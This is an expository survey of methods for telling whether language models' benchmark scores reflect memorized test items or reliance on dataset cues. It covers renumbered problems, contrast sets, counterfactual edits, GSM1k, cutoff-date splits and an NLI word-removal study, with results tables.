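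Changing a problem's numbers makes a memorized answer wrong but leaves most cues in place, so a drop in score after renumbering is better evidence of memorization than a drop after paraphrasing. Such a drop doesn't show that memorization raised the published score. Qwen2.5-Math did just as well on the renumbered GSM8K problems when it could reason, so it seems to have memorized answers that it didn't need under normal conditions. On harder problems, where its reasoning often fails, memorized answers could still raise its score.

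Lan and colleagues summarize the evidence as a *contamination confidence*. They convert the p-value of the gap into an upper bound on how strongly the data favor contamination:

B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p), confidence = B / (B + 1)

This applies for p below about 0.37, and above that the confidence is 0.5. At p = 0.05, B is about 2.5 and the confidence is 0.71. They describe the confidence as a measure of how severe the contamination is, but it depends on the sample size as well as the gap. With enough items, even a tiny gap would give a confidence close to 1, so the evaluator should report the gap too.

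Without reasoning, GPT-4o scored 38.0% on MATH-500 and 32.9% on the renumbered version, with a confidence of 0.98. GPT-5.1's gap was 2 points, with a confidence of 0.55. Qwen2.5-Math's accuracy on the same benchmark differed by only 1.6 points, but its average probability for the correct answer's first token was 0.36 on the original items and 0.27 on the renumbered ones, a highly significant difference. Evaluators should therefore use token probabilities when they have access to them.

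The probe needs problems with numbers that can be changed, which excludes most NLI and reading benchmarks. It also needs a model that will answer without reasoning when prompted to. GPT-5.1 did so at least 98% of the time, but Lan and colleagues expect that such prompts may work less well on future commercial models, as developers train them more heavily to reason step by step.

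## Editing items so that the correct answer changes

An evaluator can change the correct answer to an item in almost any task by making a small edit to the item's meaning, so that a model that still gives the old answer is wrong. Replacing the numbers in an arithmetic problem has a similar effect, but most language benchmarks have no numbers to replace.

### Contrast sets and consistency

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, gave this method its usual form. They start from a test item, which they call the *pivot*, and consider all the inputs that differ from it only slightly, together with their correct labels. These make up the *local decision boundary* around the pivot:

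{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here x is the pivot, x′ is a nearby input with the correct label y′, d is the distance between two inputs, and ε is a small limit. A contrast set is any sample from this collection, usually inputs whose correct label differs from the pivot's. Nobody has a good formula for d when the inputs are sentences, so experts judge which edits are small.

A model is *consistent* on a contrast set if it gets every member right, including the pivot. Suppose each set has a true-or-false item and one edited version with the opposite answer. A model that ignores the edits gets exactly one item in each set right, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is 0%. Random guessing gives a consistency of 25%. Larger sets are harder to get completely right, so consistency figures from different benchmarks aren't comparable.

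One of the experiments tested a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser got 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones right, but it got both right in only 17.3% of pairs. If it always chose one of the two plausible structures, it must have given both sentences the same structure in about 76% of pairs, which can't be calculated without the pair score.

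### Building a contrast set

The procedure is mostly the one that Gardner and colleagues recommend:

1. List the abilities that the benchmark should test. For the reading benchmark DROP, these include counting and putting events in order.
2. Draw pivots from the test split.
3. Edit each pivot to change its answer, and change as little else as possible, so that any cues stay in place.
4. Record which ability each edit targets, to make it possible to count errors by type.
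5. Don't look at a model's answers while editing. Otherwise the edits drift toward that model's particular weaknesses.
6. Ask people who didn't write the edits to answer both versions, as a check on the labels and the difficulty.

Most edits took one to three minutes each, so 1,000 would take 17 to 50 hours. The parsing edits took about 15 minutes each. Gardner and colleagues think a benchmark's creators should make these edits before release, because the creators know best what the items should test.

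They built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. Every model did worse on the edited items. The smallest drop was 4.6 points, on a dataset of arguments for and against various claims. The largest was on DROP, where the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2 and consistency was 39.0%. On IMDb, a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2% and consistency was 77.8%.

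Harder items don't seem to explain most of the model's loss. On the four datasets where the researchers tested themselves, their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, always less than the model's. DROP wasn't one of the four, and some of its edits deliberately added reasoning steps, but the model scored higher on those (67.5) than on edits that reordered events (47.3). Questions in DROP usually follow the order of events in the passage, so a model can learn to answer from that order, and reordering the events makes this cue misleading.

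Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets can reveal a model's failures but can't confirm its competence, because nobody can write and label every possible edit of a pivot. The edits people write may also be too alike, so a model could pass by handling only the few features they change. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that workers who rely on simple patterns change only a few of the features that determine the label.

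### Counterfactually augmented data

At about the same time, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, collected similar edits, mainly to train better classifiers. Crowd workers made four edited versions of each SNLI pair by rewriting either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels. BERT trained on 8,300 pairs that included these edits got 64.6% of the items with rewritten premises right, compared with 44.6% after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs. Its accuracy on ordinary items was about 4 points lower.

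Their results also help an evaluator decide whether to edit the premise or the hypothesis of an NLI item. The table gives the percent accuracy of two classifiers trained on all of SNLI.

| Classifier | Original items | Premise rewritten | Hypothesis rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 69.0 | 15.4 | 53.2 |
| BERT, whole item | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

The 15.4% is almost exactly what one would expect, because the hypothesis-only classifier doesn't take the premise as input and so gives the same label as before. If that label was right for the original item, it is wrong for both rewritten premises. In the 31% of items where it was wrong, it is now right for one of the two, which gives about 15.5%.

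When workers rewrote the hypothesis instead, they often added new cues that matched the new label. For example, "no" was among the words they most often added to turn an entailment into a contradiction. An evaluator who wants to keep the original cue should therefore edit only the premise. BERT's 36-point drop on rewritten premises is more likely to come from reliance on cues than from memorization, because it was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, which are unlikely to contain SNLI's test items.

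### What a wrong answer can mean

Recent models may well have been trained on SNLI's test items, so a wrong answer after an edit is harder to interpret. As with the bamboo-sticks item, a model can repeat the old label either because it memorized the original item or because the edit left a cue unchanged.

The evaluator should count how often the model repeats the old answer and compare this with how often it would do so by chance. With two labels, every wrong answer after the edit is the old answer, so the count gives no information beyond the accuracy. With three labels, a model that errs at random picks the old answer in half of its errors. When the answer is a name or a number, chance matches are rare, so a repeated answer is much less likely to be a random error.

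A model can also lose accuracy without repeating old answers. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,200 questions about 100 Wikipedia passages on famous topics, then replaced the names, dates and numbers in each passage with invented ones. On reasoning questions whose answers changed, all nine models they tested lost 6.5 to 8.1 points, but only 1.0 to 3.2% of their wrong answers matched the original answer. An evaluator who looked only at the drop could easily have concluded that the models were reciting facts.

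Because the questions were new, this experiment tested memory of facts rather than of test items. Replacing all the names and numbers may have made it obvious that the old facts no longer applied. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced about half of them, accuracy fell further than with full replacement. A one-word edit to a memorized test item leaves far more of the original in place, so it could lead models to repeat the original answer more often.

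### Using cues that point to the wrong answer

To separate memory from cue use, the evaluator needs items on which the two would lead to different answers. The evaluator can get these by taking the test items that the suspect model got right, splitting them into easy and hard with the earlier hypothesis-only classifier, and rewriting only the premises to change the correct answer. The table shows one easy item and one hard item. The item about the man is invented.

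| | Cue points to the original answer | Cue points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | A man is sleeping. |
| Original premise | A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock. | A man sleeping on a park bench beside a cat. |
| Original answer | Contradiction | Entailment |
| Answer suggested by the cue | Contradiction ("not") | Contradiction ("sleeping") |
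| Edited premise | A woman giving away bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock. | A man lying on a park bench beside a cat. |
| New answer | Entailment | Neutral |
| A model that remembers the label answers | Contradiction | Entailment |
| A model that follows the cue answers | Contradiction | Contradiction |

The sleeping-man item can separate the two explanations, unlike the bamboo item, because each explanation predicts a different label. A model that got the original right did so despite the cue, so it had either memorized the answer or inferred it. If it inferred the answer, it should now output "neutral". If it still outputs "entailment", that is evidence of memorization, because the cue points to "contradiction". The edit works best when the new answer differs from both the old one and the one the cue suggests, which requires at least three labels.

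The figures in the next table are also invented. They show the percentage of edited items on which each of four imaginary models gives each answer, with 200 items of each kind.

| Imaginary model | Cue pointed to the original answer: repeats it | Cue pointed elsewhere: repeats the original answer | Cue pointed elsewhere: gives the cue's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers labels | 40 | 38 | 4 |
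| Follows cues | 40 | 6 | 20 |
| Does both | 55 | 25 | 12 |
| Reference model | 8 | 6 | 5 |

When the cue agrees with the original answer, the model that memorized labels and the model that follows cues both repeat that answer 40% of the time. When the cue favors a different answer, the model that memorized labels repeats the original answer 32 percentage points more often than the reference model (margin of error about 7 points), while the model that follows cues repeats it no more often than the reference model.

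The reference model is necessary because even a competent model sometimes misses a one-word change and gives the old answer. In real data, a model that relies heavily on cues will have answered few cue-opposed items correctly, so there may not be enough to edit. A hypothesis-only classifier also cannot detect cues that depend on both sentences. For example, "A man is sleeping" shares most of its words with the original premise, and that overlap is a cue for entailment. Removing "sleeping" from the premise weakens that cue, but the evaluator has to check that each item's edit has this effect.

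### Comparing errors with signs of recall

Another approach is to check whether the model's errors fall on the items it can recite. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and edited each one to remove the trick. In one original, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket because the last person takes the basket with the egg inside. In the edited version, only five people take an egg.

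Nine models, answering without extended reasoning, got 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the edited ones right. People got 50.5% and 80.5% right, so the edits didn't make the riddles harder in the ordinary sense. In 90.8% of their errors on the edited riddles, the models answered as if the riddle still had a trick. They may have memorized the answers to the original riddles, or they may have learned that text written like a riddle needs a clever answer, which is closer to following a cue.

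Fascendini and colleagues tested for memory with a completion probe that showed each model the first 40% of every original riddle. They compared the recall scores with accuracy, allowing for differences between models and between riddles. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of solving the original by 1.43 and the odds of solving the edited version by 0.76. If a model had a 50% chance of solving an edited riddle, that increase would lower it to about 43%. This suggests that memory of the specific riddle contributes to some of the errors on edited versions, but the effect is modest, and a general habit of looking for tricks could explain much of the rest.

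Remembering the original doesn't have to cause an error, though. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, but Claude got 34.6% of the edited versions right and Gemini got 86.0%.

The comparison is simpler when the evaluator knows what a model trained on. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) edited 279 of the hardest MATH problems, taken from both the training and test splits. MetaMath-13B, whose developers built its training data partly from the training split, solved 32.3% of the original training-split problems and 5.2% of the original test-split problems. After edits that changed the answer but not the method, it solved 7.3% and 7.8%, so its advantage on the training-split problems disappeared. Added difficulty can't easily explain this, because the same kind of edit didn't lower accuracy on the test-split problems.

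### Pairing answer-changing edits with paraphrases

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of edit to test whether models were remembering answers or computing them. They tested three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on MGSM, which has 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages. They kept only the problems that a model could solve without writing out any reasoning, since it is most likely to have memorized these. They then changed one number in each problem, or paraphrased the problem and kept its numbers. The table gives their results for English, in percent.

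| Model size | Old answer after a number changed, no reasoning | Same, with reasoning | Correct after a paraphrase, no reasoning | Same, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31 | 25 | 70 | 100 |
| 14B | 27 | 16 | 86 | 100 |
| 32B | 32 | 20 | 81 | 99 |

Across languages, the models typically gave the old answer about 30% of the time without reasoning, and usually less than 25% with it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized some answers but mostly computed them. The number edits support this better than the paraphrases do, because a memorized answer is still correct after a paraphrase.

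The rates at which models repeated the old answer are upper bounds on memorization. A check with another model found that about 10% of the number edits had left the correct answer unchanged. If the 32B model with reasoning answered all of those items correctly, removing them would cut its English rate from 20% to roughly 11%. The models also had ten attempts at each problem, which gave them more chances to produce the old answer.

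The differences between languages are another reason for caution. Without reasoning, the models repeated the old answer in 27 to 32% of cases in English, but in 43 to 51% in Japanese and 37 to 52% in Swahili. GSM8K circulates mainly in English, so the effect of memorization should be strongest in English. The rates may be higher in the other languages because the models processed the text less accurately and missed the change. Making the same edits to problems the models had never seen would show how often this happens.

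### When a model overrides the edit

A model can also give the old answer by treating the edited problem as the original. In one original problem in MATH-Perturb, three people are chosen at random from ten at a round table, and the probability that they are sitting next to one another is 1/12. In the edited version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both of the others. When the three sit together, the second presenter is in the middle a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes mentioned the new condition, interpreted it as requiring only three consecutive seats, and answered 1/12.

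Huang and colleagues attribute about 40% of o1-mini's errors on such edits, and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, to memorization of this kind. They based these estimates on reading 20 errors. If eight of 20 were due to memorization, the true share could be from about 19% to 64%. It is also hard to tell from one solution whether the model was following a remembered problem or misunderstood the new condition.

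Extended reasoning can make this worse. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces 164 altered problems: 34 from AIME, 50 from MATH-500 and 80 based on well-known puzzles. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A model treated the infertility as temporary and computed the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the famous version. In another case, a model treated the statement that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi as a typo.

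Qwen3-32B can answer with or without extended reasoning, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Problems | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Altered AIME | 43.4 | 29.6 |
| Altered MATH-500 | 47.1 | 30.6 |
| Altered puzzles | 67.7 | 37.2 |

With reasoning, the same model scored 72.8% on the original AIME problems. A second model judged that Qwen3-32B had understood the altered conditions in 96.3% of its reasoned answers to the puzzles, so it hadn't simply overlooked the changes. Most of the other reasoning models also did worse than their counterparts without extended reasoning, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 66% on the puzzles either way. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may accept unusual conditions more readily.

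Jang and colleagues added hints, for example that the problem contained no typing errors. Three versions of the hint raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.6%, still far below its 72.8% on the originals. Cutting its reasoning short raised accuracy on the altered problems to 51.5% but lowered it on the originals to 28.7%.

Overriding a condition involves memory of a familiar problem, but it doesn't show that memory raised the benchmark score. The model may be perfectly able to solve the original, and makes the mistake only because the edited version looks like a misprint of it. To check for this, the evaluator can:

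- read the reasoning, where it is available, for remarks that a condition must be a mistake
- state in the prompt that the wording is deliberate
- count repeated answers with and without extended reasoning

If the model recalls the original answer directly, it should repeat that answer more often when it answers immediately, as in the multilingual study, but if it overrides the condition, it should do so more often when it reasons at length. Jang and colleagues report accuracy but not how often the wrong answer was the original one, so their figures can't test the second prediction.

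### When the edited items leak

Gardner and colleagues published their contrast sets in 2020, and Kaushik and colleagues also released their edited items, so any model trained since then could have memorized the edited versions and their new answers. Such a model would score high on consistency without being competent. It also would not repeat the old answers, so an evaluator could wrongly conclude that it had never memorized the originals.

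The safest course is to write new edits of the same pivots and keep them private. Each edit takes one to three minutes, so 100 take between two and five hours. If the tested model does much better on the published edits than on the private ones, and a reference model scores equally well on both, the tested model was probably trained on the published ones. MemoReason's passages are templates, so its software can generate new versions, but preparing each template took about two hours.

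## Writing new items with and without the benchmark's cues

Unlike edited items, new items aren't based on ones the model may have seen. If the evaluator writes half of the new items in the benchmark's style, including its cues, and half without those cues, memory of the test items can't explain a difference in the model's performance between the halves, so the difference points to the cues.

As an invented example, suppose the premise is a sentence from last week's news, "The council voted on Tuesday to close the library." A writer with the habits of MNLI's annotators might contradict it with "The council did not vote to close the library." A writer told to avoid negation might write "The vote on the library took place on a Friday." Both hypotheses are new and contradict the premise, but only the first contains "not", a well-known MNLI cue.

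It is easier to make the two new halves equally difficult than to match new items to published ones, because the same people can write both halves in the same week from the same source texts. The evaluator also needs enough items to measure the difference in accuracy between the halves. At accuracies near 80%, the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points with 150 items in each half and 3.5 points with 1,000.

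Language models can write the items cheaply, but they add cues of their own. In the hypotheses Proebsting and Poliak collected from Mistral 7B, the word "There" occurs 16,707 times, 99% of them in entailments. The word isn't a strong cue in SNLI, so a classifier trained on SNLI wouldn't reveal the problem. The evaluator should also train a classifier on the new items. People should check the labels too, since Proebsting and Poliak agreed with only 70% of Mistral's intended entailments.

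A model might also reproduce old items from memory when asked for new ones. Proebsting and Poliak compared GPT-4's hypotheses with SNLI's for the same premises and labels. On average, 20% of the distinct words in a pair appeared in both hypotheses, and a manual review of thousands of examples suggested that the models weren't paraphrasing SNLI either.

### GSM1k

The best-known test with new items uses only items that imitate the benchmark. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, 1,205 problems modeled on GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems of a given length and wrote a new one with the same number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped any problem on which the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed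 this step and a final audit. The team discarded another 170 to match the numerical size of GSM8K's answers.

GSM1k seems to match GSM8K well. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. But people can miss small differences in wording, so a text classifier like Braun's would be a stricter check.

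Accuracy fell by up to 8 points on the new problems. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets. The leading models may still have been contaminated. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and its developer seems unlikely to have filtered the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models can solve the new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones.

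A gap doesn't prove memorization either. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's test items tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps but assigned the items a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8K items in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems, or picked the version of a model with the best benchmark scores. Either could produce a gap without leaked items. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* likewise concludes that the results don't separate contamination from other explanations.

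GSM1k also can't reveal a shortcut that works equally well on GSM8K and GSM1k. Suppose a model has learned from GSM8K that the solution to a problem uses every number in it. If this is equally true of GSM1k, the shortcut will help the model just as much there. To detect it, the writers would have had to put an irrelevant number in half of the new problems.

GSM1k is less useful now than it was in 2024. Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which is based on it, has been out of use since January 2025, with five models scoring above 95%. Zhang and colleagues had promised to publish the problems by June 2025, and a Scale AI dataset named *gsm1k* is now on Hugging Face, so newer models may have trained on it.

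Researchers still use the comparison. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the SDAR-Chat models scored 2 to 7% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and takes this as a sign of contamination. Leaked GSM1k problems can't explain the drop, because they would have made it smaller, but the other explanations for a gap still apply.

### Why a training cutoff is not enough

Writing new items is slow, so many evaluators take a benchmark with dated items, split it at the model's training cutoff, and treat the later items as new. If accuracy is lower on the later items, they suspect contamination.

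How the questions are made can affect whether such a decline appears. In *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote 1,643 multi-step questions based on mathematics and physics papers posted over 26 months. Eight models scored 2.19 points higher on average on questions from papers posted after their cutoffs. The researchers then blanked out terms in the abstracts of 400 of these papers and had three of the models fill them in. On this task, the models were 0.7 to 2.3 points less accurate for papers posted after their cutoffs. An evaluator could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about contamination from the same source papers, depending on the question format.

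Rewriting items can also hide a decline in performance after a model's training cutoff. LiveCodeBench is a collection of dated programming-contest problems, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on those published after their cutoffs. When a language model reworded 400 of the problems without changing their solutions, there was no longer a clear decline, probably because rewording makes the original problems harder to recall.

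*Test of Time* tested this with 40 papers from OLMo 2's training data, using a method that estimates how much each training document influenced an answer. The source paper ranked first in influence among 10,000 documents for 31 of the 40 fill-in questions, but for only 7 of the 40 questions written by a language model. The sample is small, but the result supports the paper's warning that the absence of a decline doesn't rule out contamination.

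Results can also suggest contamination where there is none. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. The models can't have memorized these outcomes, yet four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions. A model knows more about the months around its cutoff than about later ones, which gives it a legitimate advantage on earlier questions that looks just like contamination.

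Zhang and Stadie prove that scores and dates alone can't separate contamination from fading knowledge. If a model's average error on questions from before its training cutoff is 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, contamination could have lowered it by anything from 0 to 0.85, and more questions won't narrow that range. The evaluator needs outside information, such as scores from an uncontaminated model whose knowledge fades at the same rate.

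Another option is to look for a sudden drop at the cutoff, since knowledge should fade gradually. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o's accuracy relative to newer models fell by 9.0 points at its cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its cutoff. Neither had a significant drop at the other dates tested. Writing two sets of new items in the same week avoids the problem, because fading knowledge affects both sets.

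### Accuracy without nouns

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used such a pair of sets to explain an odd result from *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021). In that paper, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues had deleted whole classes of words from MNLI. Without nouns, one hypothesis became "The third was a different from the first two." BERT's accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 69.8%, although many items no longer made sense. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues attributed this to cues that BERT had learned from MNLI's training split.

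Large language models may also have seen the items themselves. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the experiment with eight of them and some older classifiers. To compare systems with different starting accuracies, they calculated *retention*, the share of above-chance performance that survives:

R = 100 × (accuracy on changed items − chance) / (accuracy on intact items − chance)

On MNLI, Olmo 3 32B scored 90.8% on intact items and 73.3% without nouns. Chance is 33.3%, so the share of above-chance accuracy it kept was R = 100 × (73.3 − 33.3) / (90.8 − 33.3), or 70%. On the first round of ANLI, removing the nouns lowered its accuracy from 74.0% to 42.5%, so R was 23%.

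These accuracies include the correction for answer bias mentioned earlier. Without nouns, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 96% of MNLI items, up from 63% with them. The correction subtracts each answer's average score over all items from the model's score for that answer, then selects the answer with the highest result.

Suppose a model's average log-probabilities without nouns are −0.5 for "neutral", −2.0 for "contradiction" and −2.5 for "entailment". On one item, its scores for these labels are −0.8, −1.2 and −2.6, so its uncorrected answer is "neutral". Subtracting the averages gives −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1, which changes the answer to "contradiction". The method doesn't use the correct labels. For GPT-4o on MNLI, it reduced the drop in accuracy from 28.2 to 20.9 points. It requires the model's answer probabilities, so the figures for Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 are uncorrected.

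The systems that answer directly had a retention of 36 to 72% on MNLI without nouns, but only 14 to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference on MNLI, where Olmo 3 7B kept 68% and the 32B version 70%. Exposure to MNLI could explain the gap, but MNLI also has more cues than ANLI, whose annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled a strong model.

### Checking for exposure

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first looked for signs that models had seen MNLI more than ANLI. They hid one word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. On tasks with two sentences, the model was right 43–70% of the time, but the hidden word often appeared in the other sentence, so the model could copy it without having memorized the item. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35%, and the model recovered ANLI's words about as often as MNLI's.

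They then used Min-K%++, which scores how familiar a text's least likely words are to a model. Higher scores suggest exposure. Olmo 3 32B averaged −1.07 and −1.03 on ANLI's first two rounds and −1.88 on MNLI, so ANLI looked more familiar. The premises may explain this, since a search of OLMo 2's training data found the Wikipedia premises of 72% of first-round ANLI items but the premises of only 21% of MNLI items.

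Having seen a premise in training didn't seem to help the models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared items whose premises were in the training data with the rest, for four models, four sets of items and five kinds of damage. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only 7 of the 80 comparisons, where about four would be expected by chance, and those 7 differences went in both directions.

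This is good evidence that familiarity with the premises isn't the explanation. It is weaker evidence about whether the models memorized whole items, because a premise alone doesn't reveal the label, and the search found too few hypotheses to test them separately. The search also found only exact matches, and OLMo 2's data are only a stand-in for what Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B trained on.

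### Checking for cues

If cues explain the result, damaging the items should reduce accuracy less on those that can be solved from cues than on the others. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple hypothesis-only classifier and called the 54.3% of MNLI items it got right easy. The table shows how many fewer points of accuracy Olmo 3 lost on easy items than on hard ones.

| Change to MNLI items | Olmo 3 32B | Olmo 3 7B |
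|---|---|---|
| Nouns removed | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Words shuffled | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| Premise removed | 18.1 | 17.0 |

The last row is the least informative, because easy items are defined as those a classifier can label without the premise. Qwen3.8-27B also lost 2.0 points less on easy items without nouns.

The advantage reversed when only nouns and verbs remained, which removed function words, including "not", "no" and "never". The three models then lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on easy items than on hard ones, as expected if those words had carried the cues.

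The results for adverbs support the same conclusion. Standard part-of-speech taggers count "not" and "never" as adverbs. Adding adverbs back to the nouns and verbs raised the retention of the four open-weight models by 19 to 24 points on MNLI, but by only 1 to 5 points on ANLI. However, the models were so close to chance on ANLI that restoring one part of speech may not have been enough to help.

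### The 368 new items

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then created items that could not have been in the tested models' training data. They took premises from Wikipedia articles and news summaries created after September 1, 2026, and excluded any with a 13-word match in OLMo 2's training data. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, which were not tested, wrote hypotheses for each premise in two styles. For the first style, both models followed MNLI's instructions and were given examples from its training split. For the second, they were instructed to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

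Fourteen volunteers labeled the items without seeing the intended answers. The researchers kept an item only if every label it received matched the intended one and nobody reported a problem with it. This left 168 items in MNLI's style and 148 cue-free ones. The other 52 items pair sentences from the first and current versions of new Wikipedia articles.

The hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI got 65.5% of the MNLI-style items right and 41.9% of the cue-free ones, so the instructions had removed most of the cues it had learned. The classifier can't detect new cues that the two writing models may have introduced, and 148 items are too few to train a good classifier to find them.

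The council example shows what each kind of damage leaves behind. The intact premise is "The council voted on Tuesday to close the library."

| | Premise | MNLI-style hypothesis | Cue-free hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns removed | The voted on to close the. | The did not vote to close the. | The on the took on a. |
| Only nouns and verbs | council voted Tuesday close library | council did vote close library | vote library took place Friday |

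Removing the nouns leaves "not" in the MNLI-style hypothesis but almost nothing useful in the cue-free one. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes the "not" but leaves the conflict between Tuesday and Friday. A model that uses cues should therefore do better on MNLI-style items when the nouns are removed, and better on cue-free items when only nouns and verbs are left. Both kinds of item are new, so memory of MNLI can't help with either.

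When nouns were removed, all eight models had higher retention on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free items, but when only nouns and verbs were left, the seven models tested had higher retention on the cue-free items. The table gives retention in percent.

| Model | MNLI, no nouns | New MNLI-style, no nouns | New cue-free, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | New MNLI-style, nouns and verbs | New cue-free, nouns and verbs |
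|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 72 | 47 | 29 | 49 | 71 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 70 | 75 | 57 | 19 | 50 | 62 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 68 | 73 | 54 | 14 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 54 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 60 | 51 | 26 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 53 | 49 | 25 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 52 | 37 | 23 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 50 | 42 | 38 | – | – |

With the nouns removed, every model kept at least as much of its accuracy on the new MNLI-style items as on MNLI itself, so models don't need memory of MNLI to do well without nouns. This doesn't rule out a small contribution from memory on MNLI, because the new items are easier and contain more of the cues that the classifier learned.

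The difference between the two styles is less certain for individual models. With so few items, the margin of error on one model's gap without nouns is roughly 15 points, and only the gaps for Qwen3.8-27B and the two Olmo models clearly exceed it. The agreement among eight models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same items. If the cue-free items happened to depend more on their nouns, every model would be affected.

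The two styles also differ in ways other than their cues, such as the greater length of the cue-free hypotheses. Comparing items within the MNLI style avoids this problem. When nouns were removed, the models lost 11 to 28 fewer points on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly than on the others, and the 95% interval excluded zero for seven of the eight models. This is the study's most convincing evidence for cues, because the items share the same instructions and writers, and no model had seen them.

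The reversal with only nouns and verbs is harder to interpret, because "not" is part of the meaning as well as a cue. Without it, the council hypothesis reads "council did vote close library", which seems to follow from the premise. Even a model with no shortcuts would probably answer "entailment", which the evaluator would count as an error. Some of the loss on MNLI-style items must come from changes like this. The results without nouns don't have this problem, since it's hard to see how a model could legitimately label "The did not vote to close the."

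### How much of the gap the cues explain

Averaged over the eight models, retention without nouns was 61% on new MNLI-style items, 48% on cue-free items and 25% on ANLI. Removing the known cues therefore accounts for 13 points of the 36-point gap between the MNLI-style items and ANLI, leaving 23 points unexplained.

Stronger word cues in the cue-free items are unlikely to explain this. The MNLI classifier got 41.9% of those items right, and similar classifiers trained on ANLI's own hypotheses got 42.0 to 43.1% right on ANLI's three rounds. Difficulty seems a more likely explanation, because the models got 93 to 98% of the intact cue-free items right but only 51 to 78% on ANLI. An easy item may contain more information than a model needs, so the model can still answer it after some words are removed. New cue-free items as hard as ANLI's would test this.

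Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that robustness on familiar NLI benchmarks reflects shortcuts rather than memorization. Their results support this for part of the gap and show that memorization isn't needed to explain the rest, but they don't show that shortcuts account for the whole gap.

### Results that don't fit

On MNLI, the hosted models (those run on a provider's servers) didn't show the expected advantage on easy items. When nouns were removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a reliable advantage on easy items only when the premise was missing, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 had none. But on the new MNLI-style items, all four lost less on easy items than on hard ones, so they can use the same cues.

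These models may have memorized part of MNLI. Memorization would help on hard items as well as easy ones, which could hide the effect of the cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis say they can't rule this out because the training data are private. The models may also use cues that a simple classifier misses, such as shared words between premise and hypothesis. The tests on hosted models were also smaller, with at most 2,000 MNLI items.

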